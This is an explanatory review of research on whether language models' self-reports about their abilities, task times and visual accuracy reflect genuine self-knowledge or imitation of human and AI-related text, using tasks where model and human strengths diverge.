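# Testing whether AI models describe themselves or imitate human self-description, using tasks where their abilities differ from ours

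## Why unusual abilities can reveal whether a model knows itself

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give fluent first-person answers to questions about themselves, such as whether they can reliably multiply six-digit numbers, how long they will need for a programming task, or how they arrived at a sum. A model's statement about its own abilities, behaviour, states or methods is called a self-report. If self-reports really described the model, developers could use them to predict where it would fail. Whether they do is an open research question, and one way to study it is to use tasks on which models and people have different strengths and weaknesses.

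The doubt about whether models describe themselves comes from how they learn. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, mostly written by people. That text includes many remarks people make about themselves, such as that they find long division tedious or can't remember names. Developers then train the model further to reply as a helpful assistant. If a user asks the model whether it finds long division hard, a likely reply is that it takes care and mistakes are easy to make, because that is what people mostly say about it. The model can produce this reply from what it has learned of people's writing about long division, without any information about how often it gets long division right.

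Such a reply can even be true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for such systems, because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. A rich, detailed self-report does not establish that a model introspected, either. *Missing the Subject* (Zakharova) compares such a report to the diary of a fictional character, which may read as deeply introspective, though the reader cannot tell from it what introspection, if any, the novelist did.

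Long division is therefore a poor test, since an honest answer and one copied from human self-description might well be the same. The two answers differ where the model's competence profile, the pattern of its success rates across kinds of task, differs from the human one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, described this as a difference in the "shape" of capabilities, which can persist even when a model and people have the same average score on a benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100. Conversely, Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, after reading instructional material in its prompt, while a person might need several weeks of study. Both models are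 old now, and current systems may not have the same gaps. The experiments need questions or tasks that are easy for people and hard for the model, or the reverse, which this report calls divergent items.

### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose a model gives a sensible account of what it can do. One explanation is that it has a self-model, meaning information inside it that tracks facts about that particular model and shapes the account. On the human-text explanation, the model repeats what people write about themselves or about what people find difficult. On the AI-text explanation, it repeats what people and earlier chatbots have written about AI systems in general.

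Letter counting shows how to distinguish a model's self-knowledge from imitation of human text or of text about AI. Literate adults find it trivial to count the letters in a long word, but writing about language models is full of complaints that they do it badly, because they receive text as tokens of several letters each rather than letter by letter. If a model that miscounts reports confidence, that fits imitation of human text. If it reports doubt, it is probably not imitating people on this point, but it could be drawing on either a self-model or text about AI. For a newer model that counts perfectly, a self-model and human text both predict confidence, while text about AI predicts doubt. Testing either model alone therefore can't separate all the explanations. The test also needs tasks that are hard for people and easy for the model, because a model that expresses doubt about everything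 would look self-aware if every task were easy for people and hard for it.

The human-text explanation is ambiguous because "what people are like" can mean how well people perform, how hard they think a task is, or how they say they do it. Experiments often treat these as the same thing, but they can differ. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The puzzle feels easy, but many people wrongly answer that the ball costs ten cents. People's accounts of how they do a task can be even less accurate. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

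A model that imitates human text presumably learns more about how hard people find tasks and how they say they do them than about how often they succeed, since people write down complaints and explanations far more often than scores. So a poor match between a model's self-ratings and human success rates doesn't rule out imitation, because the model may be repeating how hard people think the task is.

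A model's estimate of how hard a task is for humans can't replace a measurement. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models' estimates of how hard exam items are for students tend to agree with each other but differ systematically from the students' real difficulties, partly because the models cannot suppress what they know to simulate a struggling student. Human measures can also fail to predict machine performance. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found no reliable relation between how well human graders agreed with each other on an item and how well the AI's grades agreed with theirs. This result applies only loosely to other tasks, because agreement between graders is neither a success rate nor a feeling of difficulty.

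### A worked example with 1,000 items

Most tasks that an experimenter would think of are not divergent, and this can reverse a result. For example, a test might have 1,000 items, each of which the model either passes or fails. On 900 of them, the model and people both pass or both fail. The other 100 are divergent, so one passes where the other fails. The experimenter wants to know how well various sources of information predict which items the model passes.

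A predictor based only on what people find difficult gets all 900 shared items right and all 100 divergent items wrong, for a score of 900. A predictor based on real but imperfect information about this model, right 80% of the time on every sort of item, gets 720 shared items and 80 divergent items right, for a score of 800. The first predictor scores 100 points higher overall despite using no information about the model, but 80 points lower on the divergent items.

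The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a share *d* of the items is divergent, the human-difficulty predictor scores 1 − *d* overall, while a predictor using self-knowledge with accuracy *a* scores *a*. The overall score wrongly ranks the human-difficulty predictor higher whenever *d* is smaller than 1 − *a*, which here means whenever fewer than one item in five is divergent. A test designed without considering divergence could easily fall below that threshold, and choosing the items well creates other problems.

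Suppose other AI systems behave like this model on the 900 shared items and on 80 of the 100 divergent ones. A predictor that knows only how AI systems generally behave would then get 980 items right overall, far more than a predictor with real self-knowledge, and the two would tie at 80 on the divergent items. We could tell them apart only on the 20 divergent items where this model also differs from other AI systems.

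| Predictor | 900 items alike for people and model | 80 divergent items shared with other AI models | 20 divergent items peculiar to this model | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty only | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| AI systems in general | 900 | 80 | 0 | 980 |
| Self-knowledge, 80% accurate | 720 | 64 | 16 | 800 |

Twenty items are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. With a score of 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for a model's true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. Weaker self-knowledge would be hard to detect. A model with 60% accuracy would get 12 of the 20 right on average, but coin flips would get 12 or more right about a quarter of the time.

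It is reasonable to assume that AI systems share most of their peculiarities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rate or more. This is weaker evidence that models fail the same questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides more direct support. It found that models' self-descriptions are largely generic, and it estimates that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in capability across subjects is specific to the individual model. The correlated-errors study also found more overlap between more accurate models. If that continues, items peculiar to one model may get harder to find as models improve.

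Real data rarely sort themselves into such clean groups. Success comes as a rate over many attempts, people and model differ by degrees, and the model gives a rating instead of a yes or no. Researchers can then use a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together after removing from each whatever a third quantity predicts. Write S for the model's self-rating on each item, M for its actual accuracy and H for human accuracy, and let r(S,M) be the ordinary correlation between self-rating and model accuracy. The partial correlation, holding human accuracy fixed, is

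r(S,M | H) = [r(S,M) − r(S,H) × r(M,H)] / √[(1 − r(S,H)²) × (1 − r(M,H)²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation that self-rating and model accuracy would show if human difficulty were the only thing connecting them. The denominator rescales what remains after subtracting that product. Suppose self-ratings correlate at 0.5 with the model's accuracy and at 0.8 with human accuracy, and that model and human accuracy correlate at 0.6. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02, and the denominator is the square root of 0.36 × 0.64, which is 0.48. The partial correlation is about 0.04, so almost none of the apparent self-knowledge remains after controlling for human accuracy. If the first correlation were 0.7 and the others unchanged, the partial correlation would be about 0.46.

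Noise in the human data can spoil this calculation. If only 70% of the variation in measured human accuracy is real and the rest is sampling error, the two correlations that involve human accuracy shrink, the formula removes too little, and the 0.04 rises to about 0.26 even though the model has no more self-knowledge. A second problem is that holding human accuracy fixed does not control for the influence of AI text. In the case that came out at 0.46, the self-ratings might correlate at 0.75 with the average accuracy of other AI models, and this model's accuracy might correlate at 0.9 with that average. Holding that average fixed instead of human accuracy would then give about 0.09.

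When self-ratings are probabilities, as they often are, both calibration and discrimination matter. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates, so a model should pass about 70% of the tasks on which it gives itself a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to rate the tasks it will pass above the tasks it will fail, whatever its overall level of confidence. A model can have either without the other. Suppose it passes five of ten tasks. If it gives itself a 50% chance on every task, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If it says 95% on the five it passes and 90% on the five it fails, it discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. A general impression of how good AI systems are can produce decent calibration. Discrimination is harder to achieve that way, though anyone can get a good deal of it from surface cues, which are visible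 features of the question such as its length or topic.

### The comparison with an outside observer

A correct self-report is evidence of self-knowledge only if an observer without inside information would have done worse. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the advantage someone has in knowing their own states or behaviour over an outside observer with the same public evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with hunger. A person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everybody else has to rely on facial expressions, complaints or a physiological measurement. For language models, the paper proposes a strict version with two conditions: an observer who has only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover a fact about the model, and the model can, because its internal states encode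 that fact.

Psychologists made the comparison long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered the same questions about influence from one-line summaries of the details.

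The readers and observers gave nearly the same answers. Their average reports correlated at .89 for liking, .84 for sympathy, .99 for intelligence and .77 for flexibility. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated at .94 with the real effects of the details and the observers' reports at .98. On the other judgements, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the real effects (−.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy, .11 for flexibility), and the observers were no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common theories about what sways a judgement, and that these theories happened to be correct about intelligence. They proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer given a general description of the situation.

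In the terms of the worked example, the judgement of intelligence was a shared item, where common knowledge gives the right answer, and the other judgements were divergent items. Only the divergent items could have shown that the readers knew something the observers did not.

Later work suggests that human introspection is more accurate than earlier studies found. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed on nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly. The choosers' reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 on average for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about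 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers' guesses. Morris and colleagues partly attributed the poor results in earlier studies of such choices to a false assumption that everyone weighs all the attributes together, which only 40% of their participants did. They also considered whether choosers might be relying on private theories about people like themselves. If so, observers demographically closer to the chooser should have guessed better, but they did not.

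So people seem to have privileged access for some judgements but not others, and there is no reason to expect a single answer for language models either. Researchers test models with the same design, but replace the human observer with an outside predictor, which may be another model, a person or a statistic. It predicts the tested model's behaviour without consulting that model.

### What would count as introspection

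Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) offers the most permissive of the competing definitions. It counts a self-report as introspective if the report accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The paper's test case is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the system picks less likely words. A model writes a sentence about elephants, rereads it, and reports whether its temperature was high or low.

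Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example about body temperature. An experimenter measures a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer, and the person correctly says whether they have a fever. The answer is causally linked to the fever, but the person has not introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

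They also ran the elephant test again with four models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. This is good evidence that those models lack privileged access to their temperature, but it has little bearing on other facts. The definition of privileged access is hard to meet for abilities, because a third party can usually just give the model the task and mark the answer. A self-prediction that uses as much computation as doing the task would have to be more accurate than that.

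Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires more than privileged access. It also requires second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations and not merely use them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be accurate, and could draw on information no outsider has, without any second-order computation. Singh and colleagues grant that other traditions in philosophy are less strict, including one on which people know their own minds by the same inferences they apply to others. They want experiments in which the rival accounts predict different results. Divergent items distinguish self-knowledge from borrowed text, but not second-order from first-order processing, since a model might have learned facts about its own success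 rates in training and repeat them without examining its internal states. Those learned facts would still count as a self-model as defined here.

Zakharova objects on other grounds. A person who feels hungry can't wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. But a model that judges temperature from text could do the same with anyone's text, so there is a question of whose temperature it is. She also argues that current models lack a persisting subject that could introspect, and no score on a test of abilities could answer that objection.

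*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence so far on privileged access mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as reasoning about one's own policy (roughly, one's dispositions to respond) and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that accurate behaviour alone often cannot establish introspection and that researchers also need evidence from inside the network that the same process produces both the behaviour and the report.

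## Asking models how long a task will take them

Models differ from people more sharply in speed than in most abilities. An AI agent, meaning a language model inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and use other tools, can finish a programming job in minutes that would take a skilled person hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. This is largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and need to look up less. The durations in training text are mostly human ones, because people write about how long things took them. A model that bases its answer on that text should therefore overestimate its own time by a large factor, and timing the model would show whether it does.

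A model can repeat human task times only if it can estimate them, and current models estimate them fairly well. METR (2026) compared a model's estimates of these times with 34 estimates by its own staff. The model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the staff's on average, and the logarithms of the two sets correlated at 0.83. Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared Claude's estimates with tracked human times on software tasks and also found the accuracy promising, although METR puts the correlation there at only 0.46 to 0.48.

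### Estimates for tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, including debugging, summaries, logic puzzles and haikus. Before each task, the model had to answer "How long will it take you to complete this?" with a specific number of seconds. Garikaparthi then ran the task and timed it from the request to the end of the response. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

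The median estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 was 6.1 times the real duration, and its estimates correlated with the real durations at 0.55. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 3.6 times and 0.35. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median estimates below the real durations, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real durations.

GPT-5's correlation of 0.55 means that its estimates carried some information about which tasks would take longer, but that information could have come from surface cues. When Garikaparthi first asked models which of two randomly chosen tasks would take them longer, they were right nearly every time, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four and a rule such as "code takes longer than a summary" was usually enough. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 pairs that were harder to judge. In 11 of them, the task labeled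 as more difficult finished sooner, typically because it called for a short, structured answer while the "easier" task invited open-ended writing. For example, the beginner's programming exercise FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while a supposedly trivial task about swapping two variables took 20.3.

GPT-5 got 2 of those 11 pairs right, which suggests that it was judging duration by apparent difficulty. But the evidence is thin. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, but four models took the test, and the chance that at least one of four independent guessers would score that low is about one in eight. The other three models got five or six right. Three of the 11 pairs also had average times within 5% of each other, too close for anyone to be expected to order them correctly. In one of these, the task labelled harder was slightly slower on average (3.85 seconds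 against 3.72).

Changing how much a model reasons before it answers gives firmer evidence, because the runtime changes while the task stays the same. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times too long at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runtimes, which came closer to the estimates as the model produced more text. With its optional thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as many tokens on the same hardware. Its median estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.59 of the real duration, so the estimates apparently did not account for the extra reasoning.

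### Forecasts for work that takes minutes or hours

Those models are old and the tasks were tiny. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested much newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, office software, web research, programming and automated AI research. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, run in OpenAI's Codex, and Fable 5.1, run in Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, it did the task with no time limit while a timer it could not access was running.

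| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime (geometric mean) | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical factor by which a forecast missed, in either direction | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Slope of forecast on runtime | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

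All three agents usually overestimated how long they would take, but the average bias was much smaller for Astra and Fable 5.1 than for GPT-5 on its short tasks. The identical median forecasts are harder to reconcile with self-knowledge, because Sol typically finished in less than half of Fable's time and should have given shorter forecasts if it had information about its own pace.

The slope in the last row measures how forecasts change with the length of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

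log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime) + error

where β is the slope. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. If β is 0, every task gets the same forecast on average. The slope is separate from the bias, so an agent whose forecasts were always exactly double its runtime would have a slope of 1. The newer agents' slopes of 0.89 to 1.12 mean that a tenfold longer task raised the forecast by a factor of roughly 8 to 13.

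In a preliminary study, the same researchers found slopes of 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, which means that a tenfold longer task would raise their forecasts by factors of only about 1.7 and 1.6. Both agents guessed around an hour and a half for nearly everything, so their forecasts hardly discriminated between short and long tasks. Opus still had decent calibration, with 64% of its forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the real time, because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts came that close.

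The rise from about 0.2 to about 1 may not mean that newer models know themselves better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't pool the two studies, because the models and tasks both differed. The preliminary study used only ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from scratch without seeing its source code. The agent also had to print its forecast as the first line of the session in which it did the work, so the forecast could have influenced how long it worked.

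The narrow range of tasks could lower the slope by itself. An agent's runtime varies from one attempt to the next, and no forecaster can predict that variation. If only half the variance in log runtimes came from real differences between tasks, a forecaster whose estimates scaled perfectly with each task's expected duration would still get a slope of 0.5. The more alike the tasks are, the smaller that share becomes, and the lower the slope. By contrast, the main study mixed multiple-choice questions with jobs that take hours. Anyone can tell those apart, so a slope near 1 there is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

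More information about the task didn't consistently improve the agents' forecasts either. In a follow-up on ProgramBench, Opus 5 and Sol each made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the program's documentation, then with a chance to try the program out. Sol's forecasts grew longer with more information, but it tended to stop after about 30 minutes almost regardless of the task, a habit that information about the task wouldn't reveal.

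### Changing whose time the question is about

If a model's estimate for itself is really an estimate of how long a human would take, it should give the same answer when asked about a human. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this with Fable 5 and Sol. They took tasks from a wide range of benchmarks and asked how long each would take, changing only whether the question was about "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models answered from text alone, without tools. Each question was asked in a fresh session, 4,100 in all, so that no answer could affect another.

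Any change of wording can move an estimate a little, so the researchers also measured the effect of minor rewording. Replacing "complete" with "finish" moved the estimates by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" moved them by about 3%. Asking about a human professional instead of "you" had a far larger effect, making Fable's estimates about four times as long and Sol's about three times as long.

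This result counts against the simplest version of the human-text explanation, in which a model recalls how long a task takes people and gives that as its own time. If that explanation were right, a model should give the same estimate whether it is asked about itself or about a person. The models evidently distinguish their own speed from a person's, and in roughly the right direction.

A model could forecast a shorter time for itself than for a human without knowing anything about itself in particular. It could start from the human duration and shorten it because it has read that AI systems are fast, so its answer would combine what it has read about humans and about AI. In the "frontier AI agent" condition, both models judged themselves only slightly faster than such an agent, which fits this account. But a model with real self-knowledge could give the same answer if it were in fact a typical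 agent. Sol's forecasts are harder to reconcile with self-knowledge. Sol runs for less time than Fable, but *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026), an earlier post about the same project, reports that Sol's forecasts were 1.2 times as long as Fable's.

On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a human professional, while on long ones both expected to be about ten times faster. For a reimplementation of LuaJIT, a fast version of the programming language Lua, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, which is about two years of full-time work. Sol estimated 240 and 250,000. Only on OSWorld, a benchmark in which the agent operates a desktop computer through its graphical interface, did both models expect the human to be faster.

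This pattern may explain some of the overestimates. A model that starts from human durations and shortens only the long ones will overshoot most on short tasks, which is where the largest errors in the post occurred. Sol overestimated by a factor of about 7 on an earlier version of the AgentTime collection, in which a third of the tasks were short exam questions, and by a factor of about 3 on the later version, in which under a quarter were. Other changes between the versions could have contributed, and the slopes near 1 in the main study suggest that the newer agents' errors depend less on task length.

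The models also explained their estimates for humans differently from their estimates for themselves. When estimating for a human, they occasionally named the person who had originally done the work. They explained their own times by listing the technical steps, and never mentioned being AI agents. These explanations are also self-reports, so they are poor evidence of how the models arrived at their numbers.

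Asking about "a human" instead of "you", which researchers have also done for predictions of behaviour, shows that the two estimates differ, but not that the estimate for "you" contains any extra information. To test that, researchers could calculate the partial correlation between an agent's self-forecast and its runtime, controlling for its forecast for a human. They could also have Fable and Sol forecast each other's runtimes. If each agent forecast its own runtimes better than the other did, that would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a fourfold gap between the estimates for "you" and "a human".

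### People usually err in the other direction

People often expect their own work to take less time than it does, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, a study of how people predict durations, describes considerable evidence for it. Silicon Canals recounts a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross in which 37 psychology students predicted they would finish their theses in an average of 33.9 days, but took 55.5. Even their average worst-case forecast, 48.6 days, was too short.

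The models' overestimates do not copy this bias. However, the contrast is less clear because researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate how long tasks take. *Self-regulation of time*, a study of students' time estimates, notes that results vary and that some researchers study long real-life projects while others study short experimental tasks. Many of the tasks in the model experiments were closer to the short tasks.

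An agent that overestimates its own time may still be copying from people. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and an agent 10. A person as optimistic as the thesis students would predict about 37 minutes. An agent that copied this prediction would overestimate its own time by a factor of 3.7, even though the prediction was too low for the person. The direction of the error is therefore weak evidence of where an estimate came from, and the change-of-subject test is more informative.

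### Looking back at a finished task

In Garikaparthi's experiment, GPT-4o misjudged how long its own finished tasks had taken. It typically reported 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and it reported 30 seconds for multi-step jobs that had run for ten minutes. Newer agents are far more accurate, but this is apparently because they can read the time from their own records.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks from each of their three main agents and asked how long each run had taken. They asked under five conditions, each with less information than the one before:

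1. The agent continued the finished session with its usual tools and a tool that reported the elapsed time.
2. It continued the session with its usual tools only.
3. It continued the session with no tools.
4. The model received a reconstructed transcript of the session, outside its harness.
5. The model received that transcript without timestamps and other explicit time cues.

With the elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact, and they changed little across the next three conditions. When the researchers removed the time cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the errors of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6. In that condition, Astra initially gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate.

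Session records contain many time cues. Test programs print how many seconds they took, and file listings show when each file last changed, so an agent that sees one listing early and another late can subtract to get the elapsed time. Many agents searched their own records for these cues. The AgentTime post also describes agents borrowing time estimates directly from each other in AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers. After an agent noted another agent's estimate, its own next estimate came within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched control cases.

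Besides clock readings, however, the last of the five conditions removed the model's encrypted reasoning, the hidden text it writes before answering, and with it much of the evidence of how much work the model had done. This matters most for exam questions, on which an agent does little except think. Ten of the 23 tasks were exam questions, and they account for most of Sol's and Astra's errors. Without them, the errors in the final condition were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The experiment would be cleaner with a sixth condition that removed the timestamps but kept the reasoning.

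The amount of text is a good clue to how long a run took. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, the number of events in the transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code, slightly above the 0.86 for the agents' own reports. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 for events and 0.48 for reports. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that a correlation of 0.4 remained after controlling for transcript length, and interprets this as a sign that agents track more than the number of tokens. Timestamps could also produce the remaining correlation. The later paper states that its correlations do not establish whether the reports add any information beyond transcript length.

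A model can also use length to judge how long text it didn't write took to generate. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed six models 300 pairs of responses by other systems and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. The models were told that one system had written both responses at a constant speed. With no other time cues, they chose correctly between 67% and 92% of the time, mostly by comparing lengths. An outside observer with the transcript could do the same, so accurate recall of elapsed time from a transcript is not privileged access.

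### The objection that models cannot sense their hardware

A model's runtime depends on things outside the model. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 on a consumer graphics card, or 8 through an online service with network delays. The model can't tell from the prompt which of these applies. If a person misjudges how long a letter will take to arrive, we don't conclude that they lack self-knowledge. So perhaps we can learn little from bad time estimates about states that a model could sense.

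The objection is right about the absolute number of seconds. Leaving tools aside, Wang and colleagues write generation time as the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token, and the model has no way to observe its seconds per token. One of Garikaparthi's experiments suggests that this lack of information affects estimates. After GPT-5 received feedback on how far off its estimate for one task was, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, although the tasks before and after the feedback were different.

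Hardware can't explain all the errors in models' time estimates, however. If its speed stays roughly constant, a model that knows how much text it will write can rank tasks by how long they will take, and can allow for a thinking mode that makes it write several times more. Asking about tokens instead of seconds removes the effect of hardware. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could predict the number of tokens they would use on each of 500 software repairs. The agents could inspect the code and run commands before predicting. Their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to predict too few tokens.

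That correlation is weak partly because token use varies between attempts at the same repair. Across four attempts, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, which limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach (the noise ceiling). The underestimates came largely from input tokens, which grow quickly because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step.

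Bai and colleagues also had human experts' ratings of how long each repair would take a developer. These ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 with token use. Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation for the same strength of association, so the human ratings may have predicted token use about as well as the models' forecasts. The comparison is rough because the ratings fall into only three groups.

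In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models also err in the same direction when they make estimates partway through a task. They recorded complete runs by five models, replayed each run up to a given step, and asked the model how much more of its budget it would need to finish. The budget was tokens in some environments, and money, time and storage space in a simulated warehouse. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it.

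Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a task will take and overestimate how many minutes. The two errors can't simply be combined, because the studies used different models and tasks, and an agent's time also includes waiting for tools. But if one agent predicted half its actual tokens and three times its actual runtime, its answers would imply one-sixth of its actual speed in tokens per minute. This would make sense if the model recalled its time estimate from accounts of how long such work takes instead of calculating it from the amount of text it expected to produce.

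The token results weaken the hardware objection but don't defeat it. How much text an agent will write over the next hour depends partly on what it finds while working, so a model could predict this poorly and still have accurate information about something already present inside it, such as how sure it is of an answer. Failed time and token forecasts are good evidence that these models lack an accurate model of their own pace, but weak evidence about their access to their current internal states.

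## Asking models how well they see

The hardware objection to time forecasts doesn't apply to vision, because a model's accuracy on images doesn't depend on how fast its hardware runs or on what it encounters over the next hour. Models' visual abilities also differ from people's. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) may answer college-level science questions but miscount the mugs on a table, which a person can count without effort.

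*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Across the 18 models tested, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The five best models still got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that models usually fail to see. Kelly and colleagues also started only with questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so models fail more often on the exam than they would in ordinary use.

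Other tests show a much wider gap between people and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking over an image piece by piece, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%.

Models share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), when five or more models failed the same visual task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, although it ranked first in more visual abilities than any other model.

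### Forecasts for different kinds of visual task

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) designed an experiment to separate these shared weaknesses from those specific to one model. They tested 27 open-weight models and 6 proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model answered the same 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Kim and Moon sorted the questions into 13 kinds, such as counting, text recognition, relative depth and visual maths, and scored forecasts on the 11 kinds on which the models could be ranked reliably.

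Before a model answered any of these questions, Kim and Moon gave it a one-sentence definition of one kind of question and two examples with their images. They then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would answer correctly, and averaged the replies over three wordings of the prompt. In a second format, they showed the model two kinds together and asked which it would do better on.

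The 26 open models that followed the reply format predicted 84% accuracy on average and reached 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points. A model could also predict its average accurately but be far off on particular kinds of task. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and reached 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where its 94% was one of its best results.

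Kim and Moon tested discrimination by checking whether a model gave the lower forecast to the kind it was worse at. They used 21 pairs of kinds and gave more weight to pairs with larger gaps in accuracy. The open models were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Predictions based on the other open models' average accuracy, with no information about the model itself, were right 94% of the time. When models had to choose directly between two kinds, they were right only 42% of the time, partly because 67% of all answers named whichever kind came first.

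GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon picked as a typical open model, shows what these errors look like:

| Kind of task | Its accuracy | Other open models' average | Its forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 89% | 84% | 82% |
| Spatial relations | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| Text recognition | 81% | 72% | 98% |
| High-resolution search | 76% | 66% | 82% |
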